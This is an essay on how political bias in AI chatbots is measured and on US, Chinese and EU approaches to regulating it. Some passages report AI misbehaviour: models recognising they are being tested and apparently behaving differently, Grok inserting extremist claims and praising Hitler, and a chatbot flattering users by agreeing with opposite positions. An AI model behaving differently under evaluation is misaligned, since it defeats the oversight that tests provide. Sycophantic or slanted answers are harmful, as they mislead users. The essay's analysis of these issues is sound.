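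OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT use and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all answers showed signs of political bias. This is reassuring about everyday use, but most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics, so judging even-handedness also requires the rate among political answers. If 1% of all answers were political, for example, 0.01% of all answers would equal 1% of the political ones. The evaluation also leaves out behaviour linked to web search, where the choice of sources could introduce a slant.

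### Asking the public

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 10,007 Americans judge anonymised answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, which produced 180,126 evaluations (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). The test counts an answer as unslanted if the public perceives it that way. Both Democrats and Republicans judged that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. On 18 of the 30 questions, according to Stanford GSB, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.

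*AI's Political Architecture* by Hall reports that Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated the quality of answers they saw as unslanted higher than that of answers that favoured their own side. This is evidence against the idea that people call an answer neutral only when it agrees with them. But the questions, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, had no clear right answer, and people may react differently when an unwelcome answer is true. The questions also didn't presuppose a political view, so the study didn't test how models respond to partisans.

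The different methods produce very different rankings, as Gemini and Grok show:

| Test | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Rozado's combined index | Most biased of 20 models (versions 1.5 Pro and Flash) | Second least biased (Grok Beta) |
| Anthropic's mirrored requests | 97% even-handed (2.5 Pro) | 96% even-handed (Grok 4) |
| Public ratings, late summer 2025 | Not noticeably slanted | Most left-leaning |

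Rozado's index averages four measures: the comparison with Congress, the slant of policy recommendations, the warmth of comments about politicians, and three quizzes. The model versions differ from row to row, so some of the disagreement may reflect real changes in the models. Still, a headline that calls Grok the most or least biased chatbot is incomplete without the test and the version.

### How a model can pass one test and fail another

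Suppose a tester gives a model 100 mirrored pairs of requests, and it gives equally good help in 96 of them. The tester then gives it a quiz of ten statements, five that the left would endorse and five that the right would, and makes it agree or disagree with each. A left-wing answer counts as −1 and a right-wing answer as +1. The model gives nine left-wing answers and one right-wing answer, so its average is

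$$\frac{1 - 9}{10} = -0.8,$$

close to the left-wing extreme of −1.

These results are compatible. The 96% is evidence that users on either side will usually get equal help with the kinds of task tested, though the model could still have a lean. The −0.8 is evidence that the model usually picks the left-wing option when it has to pick one, at least with this wording. It doesn't show that the model writes worse speeches for conservatives.

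Which result matters depends on how the model is used. A debating club needs a model that helps both sides equally, and it can ignore the quiz if the model doesn't volunteer its views. A foundation that uses a model to choose which policy proposals to fund should care about the quiz, because it also forces the model to choose. Forced choices are unusual in conversation, as Röttger and colleagues rightly say, but they are common when a model is one step in an automated process. Rozado has a similar concern about agents, which are programs in which a model takes actions, because a lean could affect what the program does as well as what it writes.

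### Models as graders, developers as examiners

Having people read thousands of answers is expensive, so most of these tests use a model as the grader. How well this works depends on the judgement required. When Röttger and colleagues had GPT-4 decide whether essays agreed with a statement, its labels matched human labels for 99% of one model's essays and 100% of the other's. Deciding whether two essays are equally persuasive is much harder.

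On that harder task, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But most pairs pass, so graders will often agree by chance. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would agree $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of the time. Agreement of 92% is clearly better than that, but less impressive than it sounds. Graders that agree can also both be wrong, because two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

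Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders, Claude and GPT-5, differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair when one answer merely said that the issue was complex, or when one side's essay was noticeably better argued. Claude failed such pairs. Claude's stricter standard seems closer to equal treatment, but Llama's score evidently depends partly on which model grades it.

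A grader, like a model that labels training text, may have a political lean. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Labelling articles isn't the same as comparing essays, but a grader that misses far-right content could also miss a rightward slant in an essay. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that models' ratings of slant often diverge from the public's. That is a serious fault in a test meant to measure public perception, but it matters less in a test of equal treatment, because the public can be wrong about whether two answers are equally thorough.

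In the same article, Hall mainly objects to companies grading themselves. (He discloses that he advises Meta, a competitor of Anthropic, on unrelated matters.) A company that writes its own test chooses which faults to look for and can train its model to avoid them. Anthropic's results don't look crudely rigged, since two competitors scored above Claude. Anthropic also published its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can rerun the test. But any developer can now train a model on those prompts, so an outside tester should keep some prompts secret.

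Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of transcripts in Anthropic's general behaviour audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic says little about how this changed the model's behaviour. That audit is separate from the political test, but models may easily recognise a published set of mirrored requests too. Testers can reduce the problem by using requests from real users, as OpenAI did in part.

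### Equal treatment and unequal evidence

Some critics object that mirrored requests can hide differences in evidence. Some of Anthropic's prompts are requests for research that supports a position, and the grader checks whether the evidence is similarly strong on both sides. If most studies point one way, a model can meet that standard only by exaggerating the weaker case or understating the stronger one. Suppose the evidence is lopsided in 5% of the pairs and the grader fails every honest pair of answers about them. An honest model could then score no more than 95%, so a score of 99% would be a reason to suspect that a model had misrepresented the evidence.

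*AI's Political Architecture* describes an extreme case from February 2024. A user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweeting of memes had harmed society more, and Gemini replied that both were bad and left the decision to the user. Google quickly fixed the problem. A tester who scored only balance might have passed the answer.

Defenders of mirrored requests can reply that equal treatment doesn't require equal conclusions. A model can put the same skill into persuasive essays for two users on opposite sides. If those users ask what the research shows, it can search equally hard for each, apply the same standard of proof and still report that one side has more support. A tester should score help with arguments separately from factual accuracy, and check factual answers against the evidence instead of against each other. This answers most of the objection, though somebody still has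 to decide which pairs of requests have lopsided evidence. Publishing a list of those pairs would at least let critics challenge particular entries.

The objection is also easy to abuse, because a developer can explain away any gap by claiming that one side has better evidence. The turnabout tests that Rozado and Tetlock propose rule out that excuse by keeping the evidence the same.

### What a buyer or journalist should ask to see

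A buyer should first ask the seller to state the baseline in a sentence and provide the prompts, or at least a random sample of them. The seller should also give the exact model version, the test date and the system prompt, and say whether web search was on. Without these details, nobody can tell whether the tested product is the one for sale. Federal agencies can rely on disclosure rules, but a private buyer can write the same demands into a contract.

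The score should come with the number of prompts, a margin of error and the results of rewording the prompts. If a model graded the answers, the buyer needs to know which model, what instructions it had, and how often people from both parties agreed with its grades. Agreement on the failed pairs is especially informative, since nearly everyone will agree about the easy passes.

The buyer should also ask which side got the worse answer in each failed pair. A score of 95% on 1,350 pairs leaves about 67 failures, however they are distributed. If 34 went against one side and 33 against the other, the model is slightly inconsistent. If all 67 went against conservatives, it has a consistent lean. Results for each topic and task would show whether the failures cluster, for example in jokes or in questions about immigration.

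*AI's Political Architecture* recommends that developers also document when a model stays neutral, when it states a factual conclusion and how it handles uncertainty, and that independent organisations verify these claims. Röttger and colleagues recommend that testers design tests to match how people will use the model and limit their claims to that setting. For example, a public library that wants a chatbot for questions about local ballot measures would find its own test more useful than a national ranking. It could collect fifty real questions, write a matching question from the opposing side for each, and have librarians with different political views compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

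Journalists often start with a screenshot of one outrageous answer, which can be genuine and still unrepresentative. If a model treats the two sides unevenly in 2% of pairs of mirrored requests, someone who tries 100 pairs has an 87% chance of finding at least one bad example. The reporter should ask for the whole conversation, including any earlier instructions, then run the request and its mirror image twenty times each in fresh conversations and publish how often each produced that kind of answer.

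## When a government sets the standard

Like any other buyer, a government can write a political standard into a contract for a chatbot, and a company that dislikes the standard can decline the sale. But a government can also investigate companies, fine them and ban their products. The US government is trying to use both kinds of power. Its purchasing rules affect the models that federal employees use, while a proposed consumer-protection policy would affect the models everyone else uses. The proposed policy would interfere more with other people's choices, so it needs a stronger justification.

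### What federal agencies may buy

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models built according to two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must also not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

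Factual accuracy is an obvious baseline for truth-seeking, although agencies still have to decide who is right when people dispute the facts. Ideological neutrality has no such baseline, and the order sets no test or passing score. An agency could test for neutrality with mirrored requests, a quiz or public ratings, but these methods rank the same companies' models very differently.

The word "intentionally" also narrows the rule. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning text in every corpus they audited, but a developer can end up with that imbalance by choosing text for its quality or price. A model that leaned left for this reason would contain no intentional partisan judgment. An agency could still reject it under the broader requirement that models be neutral, which contains no reference to intent. A vendor therefore can't be sure which reading an agency will adopt.

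Under the order, new contracts must require vendors to comply. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. The order is otherwise fairly flexible. It required the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, to account for technical limits, leave room for different approaches, and let vendors meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or test results.

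The budget office issued its guidance memo in December 2025. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* reports that agencies must determine whether a model complies, and that they should generally expect more information from vendors closer to the model's developer. Under the memo, agencies are to request at least an acceptable-use policy, a document describing the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. They can also ask about post-training and the results of bias tests. Agencies had until March 2026 to adopt procedures. Axios found the memo less political than the order, since the word "woke" appears only in citations of the order's title. National security systems are exempt, though the budget office encourages the people who run them to follow the memo.

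Buyers of any political leaning could reasonably ask for these documents, but judging them is harder than collecting them. For example, an official would have to decide whether a model is neutral if it handles matching left-wing and right-wing requests equally well but picks left-wing answers on a political quiz.

In February 2026 Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, calling the company "radical left" and "woke". It was the administration's most public break with an AI company, and it arose from a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms of service could limit what the military did with its models. The Department of War then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Neither the order nor the label required measuring Claude's political answers, so the episode is poor evidence of how agencies apply the two principles. It does show that a vendor can satisfy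 a neutrality test and still lose the government's business over a political dispute.

### The government as a customer

The order is easiest to defend as a decision about the government's own tools. A tax agency that puts a chatbot on its website is responsible for the chatbot's answers, much as it is for its leaflets, and voters who dislike the answers can replace the government. It would be odd to make the agency accept a product that its elected leaders considered slanted. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, which oppose the administration's plans for the private market, acknowledge that the order "may well be permissible" for models the government buys.

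The order cites three incidents. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in its pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. A third gave the answer that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. People of any politics could object to the first two, because the pictures were historically wrong and the refusal treated equivalent requests differently by race. The third is a moral judgment that most people would find absurd, but a requirement to be accurate and treat people equally would not rule it out.

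The order goes beyond such incidents. Its description of DEI includes suppressing facts about race or sex and discriminating on those grounds, but also the "incorporation of concepts" like critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. A federal employee may have good reason to ask about any of these. Psychologists, for example, disagree about how well unconscious bias can be measured and how much it affects behaviour, and a truthful model would explain that disagreement. The order's principles of ideological neutrality and truth-seeking are compatible if "incorporation" covers only slanting answers to fit an idea, but they conflict if it also covers explaining the idea.

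The narrower reading makes more sense, and the list is in the order's statement of purpose, not in its principles. But every idea on the list is associated with the left. An even-handed order would also have named something from the right, such as outputs claiming that the 2020 election was stolen. A cautious vendor may train its model to avoid the listed subjects, which would make the model less useful without making it neutral.

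Purchasing rules can also affect people outside the government. To keep a federal contract, a company that doesn't want to maintain separate models might change its model for everyone. It could instead give agencies their own system prompt, though a prompt can change a model's framing without removing the lean it learned in training. In a 2013 case about grants to groups fighting AIDS abroad, the Supreme Court held that the government may attach conditions to the work it pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say elsewhere. By that reasoning, an agency could probably require a neutral chatbot for its own staff but probably couldn't require the vendor to stop selling a progressive one to the public.

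### Steering as deception

For the private market, the administration relies on consumer protection. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain how the federal ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" would override certain state laws. The order targeted laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). The FTC (2026) announced its response on 1 July 2026 after a 2–0 vote.

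Since the 1980s the FTC has treated conduct as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning that it affects the consumer's decisions. The proposal applies this test to AI companies. Its premise is that they have represented, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. Consumers therefore assume that a model is pursuing the objective they gave it, or one they would expect. On this reasoning, a company that secretly steers the model towards another objective has misled them. The FTC's example is a company that trains a model to correct what its developers see as "historical injustices" in the facts.

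Suppose a developer advertises its chatbot as accurate, and a user asks it about crime rates among immigrants. If the model gives wrong figures because it learned them badly, the FTC would attribute the error to the limits of the technology and not count it as deception. But if the developer had secretly trained the model to leave out figures that might encourage prejudice, the FTC's theory would apply. In principle, it would apply equally to leaving out figures that reflect well on immigrants.

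The theory could also apply to companies that yield to the administration. According to Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, the FTC's examples include changing a model's answers in response to political or public pressure. A company that quietly moved its chatbot to the right to please the White House could therefore face the same complaint as one that moved it to the left to please its staff. But because the FTC focuses on intentional steering, it would probably not act against a political lean that a model picked up from unbalanced training data.

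A company can avoid liability by telling users about its other objectives. The FTC would not accept a sentence buried in the terms of service, or a single notice that later advertising contradicts. The further a model departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be. Arnold & Porter point out that practical questions remain, such as whether a company could simply announce that its model's outputs comply with anti-discrimination law. A business that adapts someone else's model may not know which objectives it should disclose.

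The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) invited comments until 31 July. At the end of August the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed it as a proposed statement. Even a final version wouldn't create new legal duties, because a policy statement only explains how an agency reads existing law. To enforce that reading, the FTC would have to bring a case against a company and persuade a court.

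### What users have been promised

The FTC has a reasonable concern. Users can't inspect how a company trained its chatbot, and they often don't know enough about the subject they're asking about to notice what is missing. If a travel site promises to list the best hotels but ranks them by the commission they pay, it misleads its customers even though every hotel on the list exists. Hidden political steering would mislead people in much the same way. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a national-security think tank, treats the integrity of these systems as a consumer-protection issue because people use them for financial, legal and medical guidance. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) also agree that consumers rely on AI companies' public statements about their models.

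Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, which criticize the policy, accept that ordinary deception law may apply if a company describes its product one way and secretly designs it another. But they object that the FTC infers a general promise of objectivity without citing any surveys, studies of what users understand, or complaints. They also note that the companies advertise different things, since xAI sells Grok as "truth-seeking" and "unfiltered" while Anthropic says it trains Claude to be "safe, accurate, and secure".

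The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that the FTC's precedents involved claims anyone could check. One company had promised that its product would help prevent disease without a study to support it, and another had charged customers without their consent. "Truth-seeking" is much vaguer. Cato asks whether the FTC could also have punished Fox News for its old motto, "Fair & Balanced", or *The New York Times* for promising "all the news that's fit to print". The comparison is good but imperfect, because most readers already know that newspapers and television channels have political leanings, while many people may think of a chatbot as closer to a calculator.

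Public opinion data give the FTC only partial help. In the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, members of both parties saw a Democratic slant in nearly all the models. People who already think a product leans left are harder to deceive about its neutrality. But the researchers had asked participants to look for slant, and users may notice much less of it when they want help with homework. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the FTC cites a figure that over 90% of users don't check a chatbot's answers further. This suggests that users trust the answers, but it doesn't show what they believe about a company's political aims. The FTC could survey users about those beliefs before basing a case on them.

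The proposal would also apply outside politics. Cato gives the example of Anthropic's Fable 5, which the government blocked over security concerns and the company later released again with stronger safeguards. Some questions then went to less capable models. Users who wanted the best possible answer to those questions didn't get it, which could count as steering by the FTC's reasoning. Anthropic could defend itself by pointing to a clear enough disclosure, but the example shows that a company can have good reasons for giving some users worse answers than its technology allows.

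### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

The main constitutional objection is that the First Amendment stops the government from restricting free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. The majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it chooses which posts to show and how to arrange them. It also wrote that the government may not "un-bias" private expression it thinks biased.

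The Future of Free Speech's *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission* applies this reasoning to training data, arguing that a developer who selects text for a corpus exercises the same kind of editorial discretion as someone who compiles other people's writing. On this view, ordering a developer to add conservative text would be like ordering a newspaper to hire conservative columnists. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF extend the argument to post-training and system prompts, and add that users have their own right to receive what a model produces.

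Courts haven't settled whether this is correct. Social media companies arrange posts that people wrote, whereas a chatbot writes new text that nobody at the company has read. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a platform makes an expressive choice when it leaves decisions about content to an AI system. In a 2025 lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

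These doubts help the FTC less than they might. A developer's claim to be speaking through a model is weakest when the model's opinion is an accident of training and strongest when the developer chose that opinion deliberately. The FTC is targeting deliberate steering, so it would be challenging the answers that look most like the developer's own speech.

Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is regulating misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment doesn't protect, and not editorial judgment. Whether that reply succeeds may depend on the remedy. Making a company stop advertising its model as objective regulates only the advertising, while making it retrain the model or attach a warning to its answers also influences the answers. Public Knowledge and the other groups complain that the proposal offers only these harsher remedies.

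Conservative and free-market critics share much of this worry. In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"*, written for a free-market think tank, Purnell and Thierer (2026) argue that the FTC could enforce the policy only by comparing a company's stated ideology with its model's outputs. Officials would then have to decide whether the outputs expressed that ideology correctly. They also compare chatbots to video games, which can promote political values without stating them on the box. This comparison is weaker than Cato's with newspapers because people don't usually rely on video games for factual explanations, but the argument about enforcement doesn't depend on it.

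### Labels a government can require

The Constitution also limits what the government can force a company to disclose. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, the government can generally require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that the FTC is instead asking companies to confess that they put ideology ahead of accuracy. A developer who removed racial slurs from a corpus might sincerely deny that this put ideology ahead of accuracy. The FTC would presumably reply that the developer can describe the filter in its own words, but the proposal gives no wording that would be sure to suffice.

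The groups would accept some factual disclosures. They suggest "model cards" with technical information in a standard format, a list of training sources, and the system prompt, which already exists and doesn't require a company to describe its own values. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some openness about system prompts. They are more cautious about requiring companies to disclose test results, because researchers still disagree about what many tests measure.

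This is close to what the order on federal purchasing already allows, since vendors can disclose a system prompt, specifications or evaluations. So both sides could support a rule that companies publish certain documents and let readers judge them. The documents would reveal an instruction to favour a party, but a system prompt wouldn't reveal a lean that came from raters or the training text, so someone would still have to test the model's answers.

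### Colorado's law

The FTC's main example of a state law that may conflict with federal law comes from Colorado. The state's original AI act would have imposed broad duties on companies to prevent discrimination by AI systems, including systems that apply the same rule to everyone but disadvantage one group in practice. These duties had little to do with chatbots' opinions. xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit, arguing that the law forced developers to discriminate. PPC Land reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April. Colorado's legislature then replaced the act with a narrower one, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

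The new law covers automated systems that companies use to help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them, lend to them or insure them. Developers must document these systems, and the businesses that use them must notify the people affected. The law also divides blame between developers and these businesses when someone sues under the state's existing discrimination laws. The state's attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. According to PPC Land, the FTC thinks the revised law "poses many of the same concerns" as the original, because a developer who fears liability may alter accurate outputs.

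For example, suppose a hiring tool predicts which applicants will stay in a job for a year, and it is right 80% of the time. One of its inputs is the length of the applicant's commute, which leads it to reject more Black applicants because fewer of them live near the office. To avoid a lawsuit, the developer removes that input, and the tool's accuracy falls to 78%. If the developer still advertises the most accurate predictions possible, the FTC would say that the developer has misled employers.

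The developer could solve the problem by telling employers about the change and its drawbacks. Federal law overrides state law when a company can't obey both, or when the state law obstructs what Congress intended. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, argues that the FTC undermines its own case by conceding that disclosure can prevent deception. If a truthful notice satisfies the FTC, the developer can obey both Colorado and federal law. Arnold & Porter say the FTC could still argue that Colorado's law obstructs federal policy by encouraging changes that are hard to disclose fully.

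That argument would face another difficulty, because policy statements don't give an agency new powers. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point to a 2010 case in which the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms, tried to enforce its own policy statement against the internet provider Comcast, and a federal appeals court threw out the order on those grounds. Executive Order 14365 separately calls for Congress to pass a law overriding state AI rules, which would hardly be necessary if the FTC could override them alone.

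Purnell and Thierer still think the FTC is right to worry about the states. A company can't easily build fifty versions of a chatbot, so the strictest large state may set the rules for every state. They want Congress to write one national framework. They also say the FTC confuses a state requiring a company to adopt an ideology with a company choosing to adopt one. So someone could consider Colorado's law unconstitutional and oppose the federal policy for the same reason.

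### Pressure without a court case

Even a policy that would fail in court can change what companies do. An FTC investigation is expensive, so a company may prefer to adjust its model quietly. Lawyers call this informal pressure "jawboning". In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban books but sent distributors notices about those it considered objectionable. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF see the same danger here, particularly because the FTC admits that the exact line for bias "may be difficult to draw".

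They also predict that the FTC will enforce the policy unevenly. xAI's Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations in May 2025, praised Hitler in July and praised Musk implausibly in November. The groups say that neither the FTC nor the administration has investigated xAI over these incidents, and that the Defense Department awarded the company a $200 million contract shortly after the Hitler posts. They contrast this with the administration's treatment of Anthropic. The contrast is fair grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't show how the FTC would use the policy. The contract came nine days before the order on federal purchasing, and the dispute with Anthropic was partly about military use.

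The FTC's choice of examples strengthens the suspicion. The agency warns of companies that correct "historical injustices" or put "so-called 'equity'" ahead of accuracy, both complaints about the left. Courts are especially hostile to viewpoint discrimination, in which the government restricts speech because of the opinion it expresses. The FTC could reduce this problem by adding examples of right-wing bias and bringing its first cases against companies on both sides. Public Knowledge and the other groups would still object, because they regard compulsory neutrality as discrimination against anyone who wants to build a model with a point of view. That objection is weaker against a rule that permits any point of view a company openly declares.

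A federal accuracy standard would also require officials to decide what is accurate. The groups cite a White House memorandum that accuses a former cybersecurity official of "falsely" denying that the 2020 election was stolen, although he was right. They also cite vaccines. A World Health Organization expert committee reviewed 31 studies and five meta-analyses and concluded that vaccines don't cause autism, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now calls that conclusion "not an evidence-based claim". The FTC hasn't proposed to judge accuracy by official statements, but a company that expected an investigation might hesitate to let its model contradict them.

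Supporters of the policy also have reason to be careful, because a later FTC could use the same theory against them. Cato gives the hypothetical example of a company whose model stresses the biological side of sex. A future commission that considers it more accurate to affirm a person's gender identity could call that emphasis an undisclosed ideological objective. It could say the same of a model that was sceptical about climate policy. Purnell and Thierer, who dislike the policy partly for this reason, add that the policy would weaken American complaints about European censorship. The theory may already extend beyond AI, since Cato reports that the FTC warned Apple News in February 2026 that its selection of news stories could deceive users.

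Some members of Congress want to limit informal government pressure. The JAWBONE Act, which the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democrat Ron Wyden introduced in 2026, would let people sue federal officials who coerce AI providers into adding, altering or removing what their models generate. It would protect developers of any political leaning, whichever party holds the presidency.

### China and the European Union

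China regulates the politics of private chatbots directly. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A model must not generate text that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The measures also require developers to make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse, and to prevent discrimination when they select it, requirements that on their own could appear in an American order.

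In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document that sets numerical thresholds for the political requirements. Developers must sample each source before collecting text from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy" information, a category that includes violations of core socialist values. Human checkers must then examine at least 4,000 items from the finished corpus, and at least 96% must pass. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones, which includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't comply by having the model avoid politics.

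China's standard thus lets a developer find out in advance whether a corpus passes, which the American order does not. But the baseline is the ruling party's view of what people may say. A corpus could pass every check and contain almost no criticism of the government, and Waight and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2 suggests that text scripted by the state can move a model's answers in the government's favour. Making the American federal standard more precise would also make it easier to enforce, even if it were unfair.

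The American proposals still differ from China's in important ways. The purchasing order governs only what agencies buy. A company that disagrees with the FTC can publish its reasons, challenge the FTC in court and keep selling its model in the meantime. A Chinese developer has no comparable way to contest the political standard itself.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also regulates training data. Article 10 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must examine their data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause discrimination that EU law forbids, and must take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The aim is closer to Colorado's concern with decisions about people than to Vance's with a chatbot's worldview. Article 10 could cover a hiring tool that marked down members of a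 particular party, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination over political opinions, but it would not cover an ordinary chatbot that favoured higher taxes.

The Act does treat a system as high-risk if its maker intends it to influence an election or how people vote. For general-purpose models, including those behind the main chatbots, it instead requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template asks them to list the web domains that supplied the most text. An auditor could use the list to compare the left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers on it, but not to find out which of their articles passed the developer's filters.

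## Leaving it to companies, users, experts or a bipartisan body

A government that sets the standard for neutrality can use it against its critics, but somebody still has to set one. Developers, users, independent experts or a bipartisan board could do so without officials dictating the standard or the whole public taking part.

Four tests help in comparing them. A decision has legitimacy if people who dislike it still have reason to accept it. Competence is the ability to judge difficult questions well. Resistance to capture means that people with a stake in the result can't easily take over the decision. Speed matters because developers release new models every few months, and users ask about a war or a disputed election within hours. Roughly, the candidates compare like this:

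| Who decides | Legitimacy | Competence | Resistance to capture | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Low | High on technology, uneven on politics | Low | Hours or days |
| Users | High for their own chatbot, low for its effects on others | Low on subjects they don't know | Fairly high, if they have real alternatives | Minutes to switch, longer to notice a slant |
| Expert panel | Depends on who picks the experts | High | Depends on who pays | Hours, once it has automatic graders |
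| Bipartisan board | High for the two parties, lower for everyone else | Depends on the appointments | Good against one party, poor against both together | Months or years |

### Developers who publish their rules

Developers decide by default, because they must choose how a model will behave before selling it. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their rules and the results of their own tests. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic released its test as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI".

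Critics can hold a company to a rule it has published. If a chatbot praises one party's tax plan, a company with no stated rule can say it intended the answer, but one that has promised balance has to admit a fault, change the rule or explain the exception. Some conservatives want more of this openness. *AI Transparency*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, argues that developers should disclose hidden design choices and cites evidence of left-wing bias in the models.

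But the company can rewrite its rule at any time, and a user who thinks a model has broken it has nowhere to appeal. The company usually tests its own model too. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* points out that this puts even well-meaning staff under pressure to define success in a way that makes the product look good and to publicise results selectively. The argument is sound, though Forum AI has a commercial interest in it because its business is evaluating models.

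Outsiders have little power to make AI companies answer their questions. In May 2026, according to MeriTalk, Republican congressman Mike Lawler and Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer wrote to seven AI companies, giving them 30 days to explain how they would keep political bias and false election information from voters. Companies face no penalty for ignoring such a letter.

Companies also respond to whoever holds power. *AI's Political Architecture* describes how Meta created outside bodies to oversee its social networks, then announced a retreat from fact-checking after the 2024 presidential election. Rules that change with election results protect people least when their side is out of power. That includes conservatives who distrusted the fact-checkers and may think the change was overdue.

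One argument for letting developers decide is that they can correct a bad answer within days. Their mistakes also affect only their own products, while a government's could affect every chatbot in the country.

### Users who choose for themselves

If users choose, nobody has to agree on a baseline. A socialist and a libertarian can use different chatbots, or give the same one different instructions, and neither imposes a view on the other. Newspapers offer some precedent. *AI's Political Architecture* cites research by economists Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, who found that in 1870 almost 90% of the urban American dailies that covered politics advertised a connection to a party. As printing became cheaper and journalism became a profession, papers began to compete on neutral facts as well. Cable television, talk radio and the internet later helped revive partisan news, so competition can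 encourage either neutral or partisan coverage.

Choice works only if the products differ and users can tell how they differ. A conservative who switched to Grok in late summer 2025 because of Musk's politics could have ended up with answers further to the left, since Americans rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. But Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that in 2026, Grok's slanted answers leaned right about four times as often as left. The two projects used different questions and judges, so they don't show users how much Grok itself changed.

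People may also choose a chatbot because it agrees with them, but the evidence is mixed. In the 2025 public ratings, Republicans and Democrats both preferred unslanted answers, although each group rated answers slanted its own way more favorably than other people did. Stray and colleagues' participants slightly preferred answers that argued their own side. The methods may explain the difference. Stray and colleagues decided in advance which answers took a side, while the researchers behind the 2025 ratings asked participants to judge the slant, and people may overlook a slant they share. Both projects also asked about single answers, and those preferences are a poor guide to which chatbot someone would keep using for a year.

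Even a user who hasn't chosen a partisan chatbot can get constant agreement. When Forum AI gave ChatGPT the statements "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy", its answers changed to agree with each one. Two people on opposite sides of the issue could consult it and both become more confident in their views.

Echo chambers may do less harm than people fear. Around the 2020 US election, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut what Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, and found no measurable effect on polarisation. That result may not apply to chatbots, which answer a person's exact question instead of showing a mix of voices as a social media feed does. Stray describes an early 2024 experiment by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and others in which conversations with several models made people of all political orientations more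 likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. The researchers had told the models to discuss politics and include their own views, but not to persuade anyone. A person's choice of chatbot may therefore influence some of their later opinions.

Letting users choose also leaves out some of the people affected by the choice. Pupils use the chatbot their school has bought, and voters have to live with the result of an election that other people's chatbots may have influenced.

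### Experts and their automatic graders

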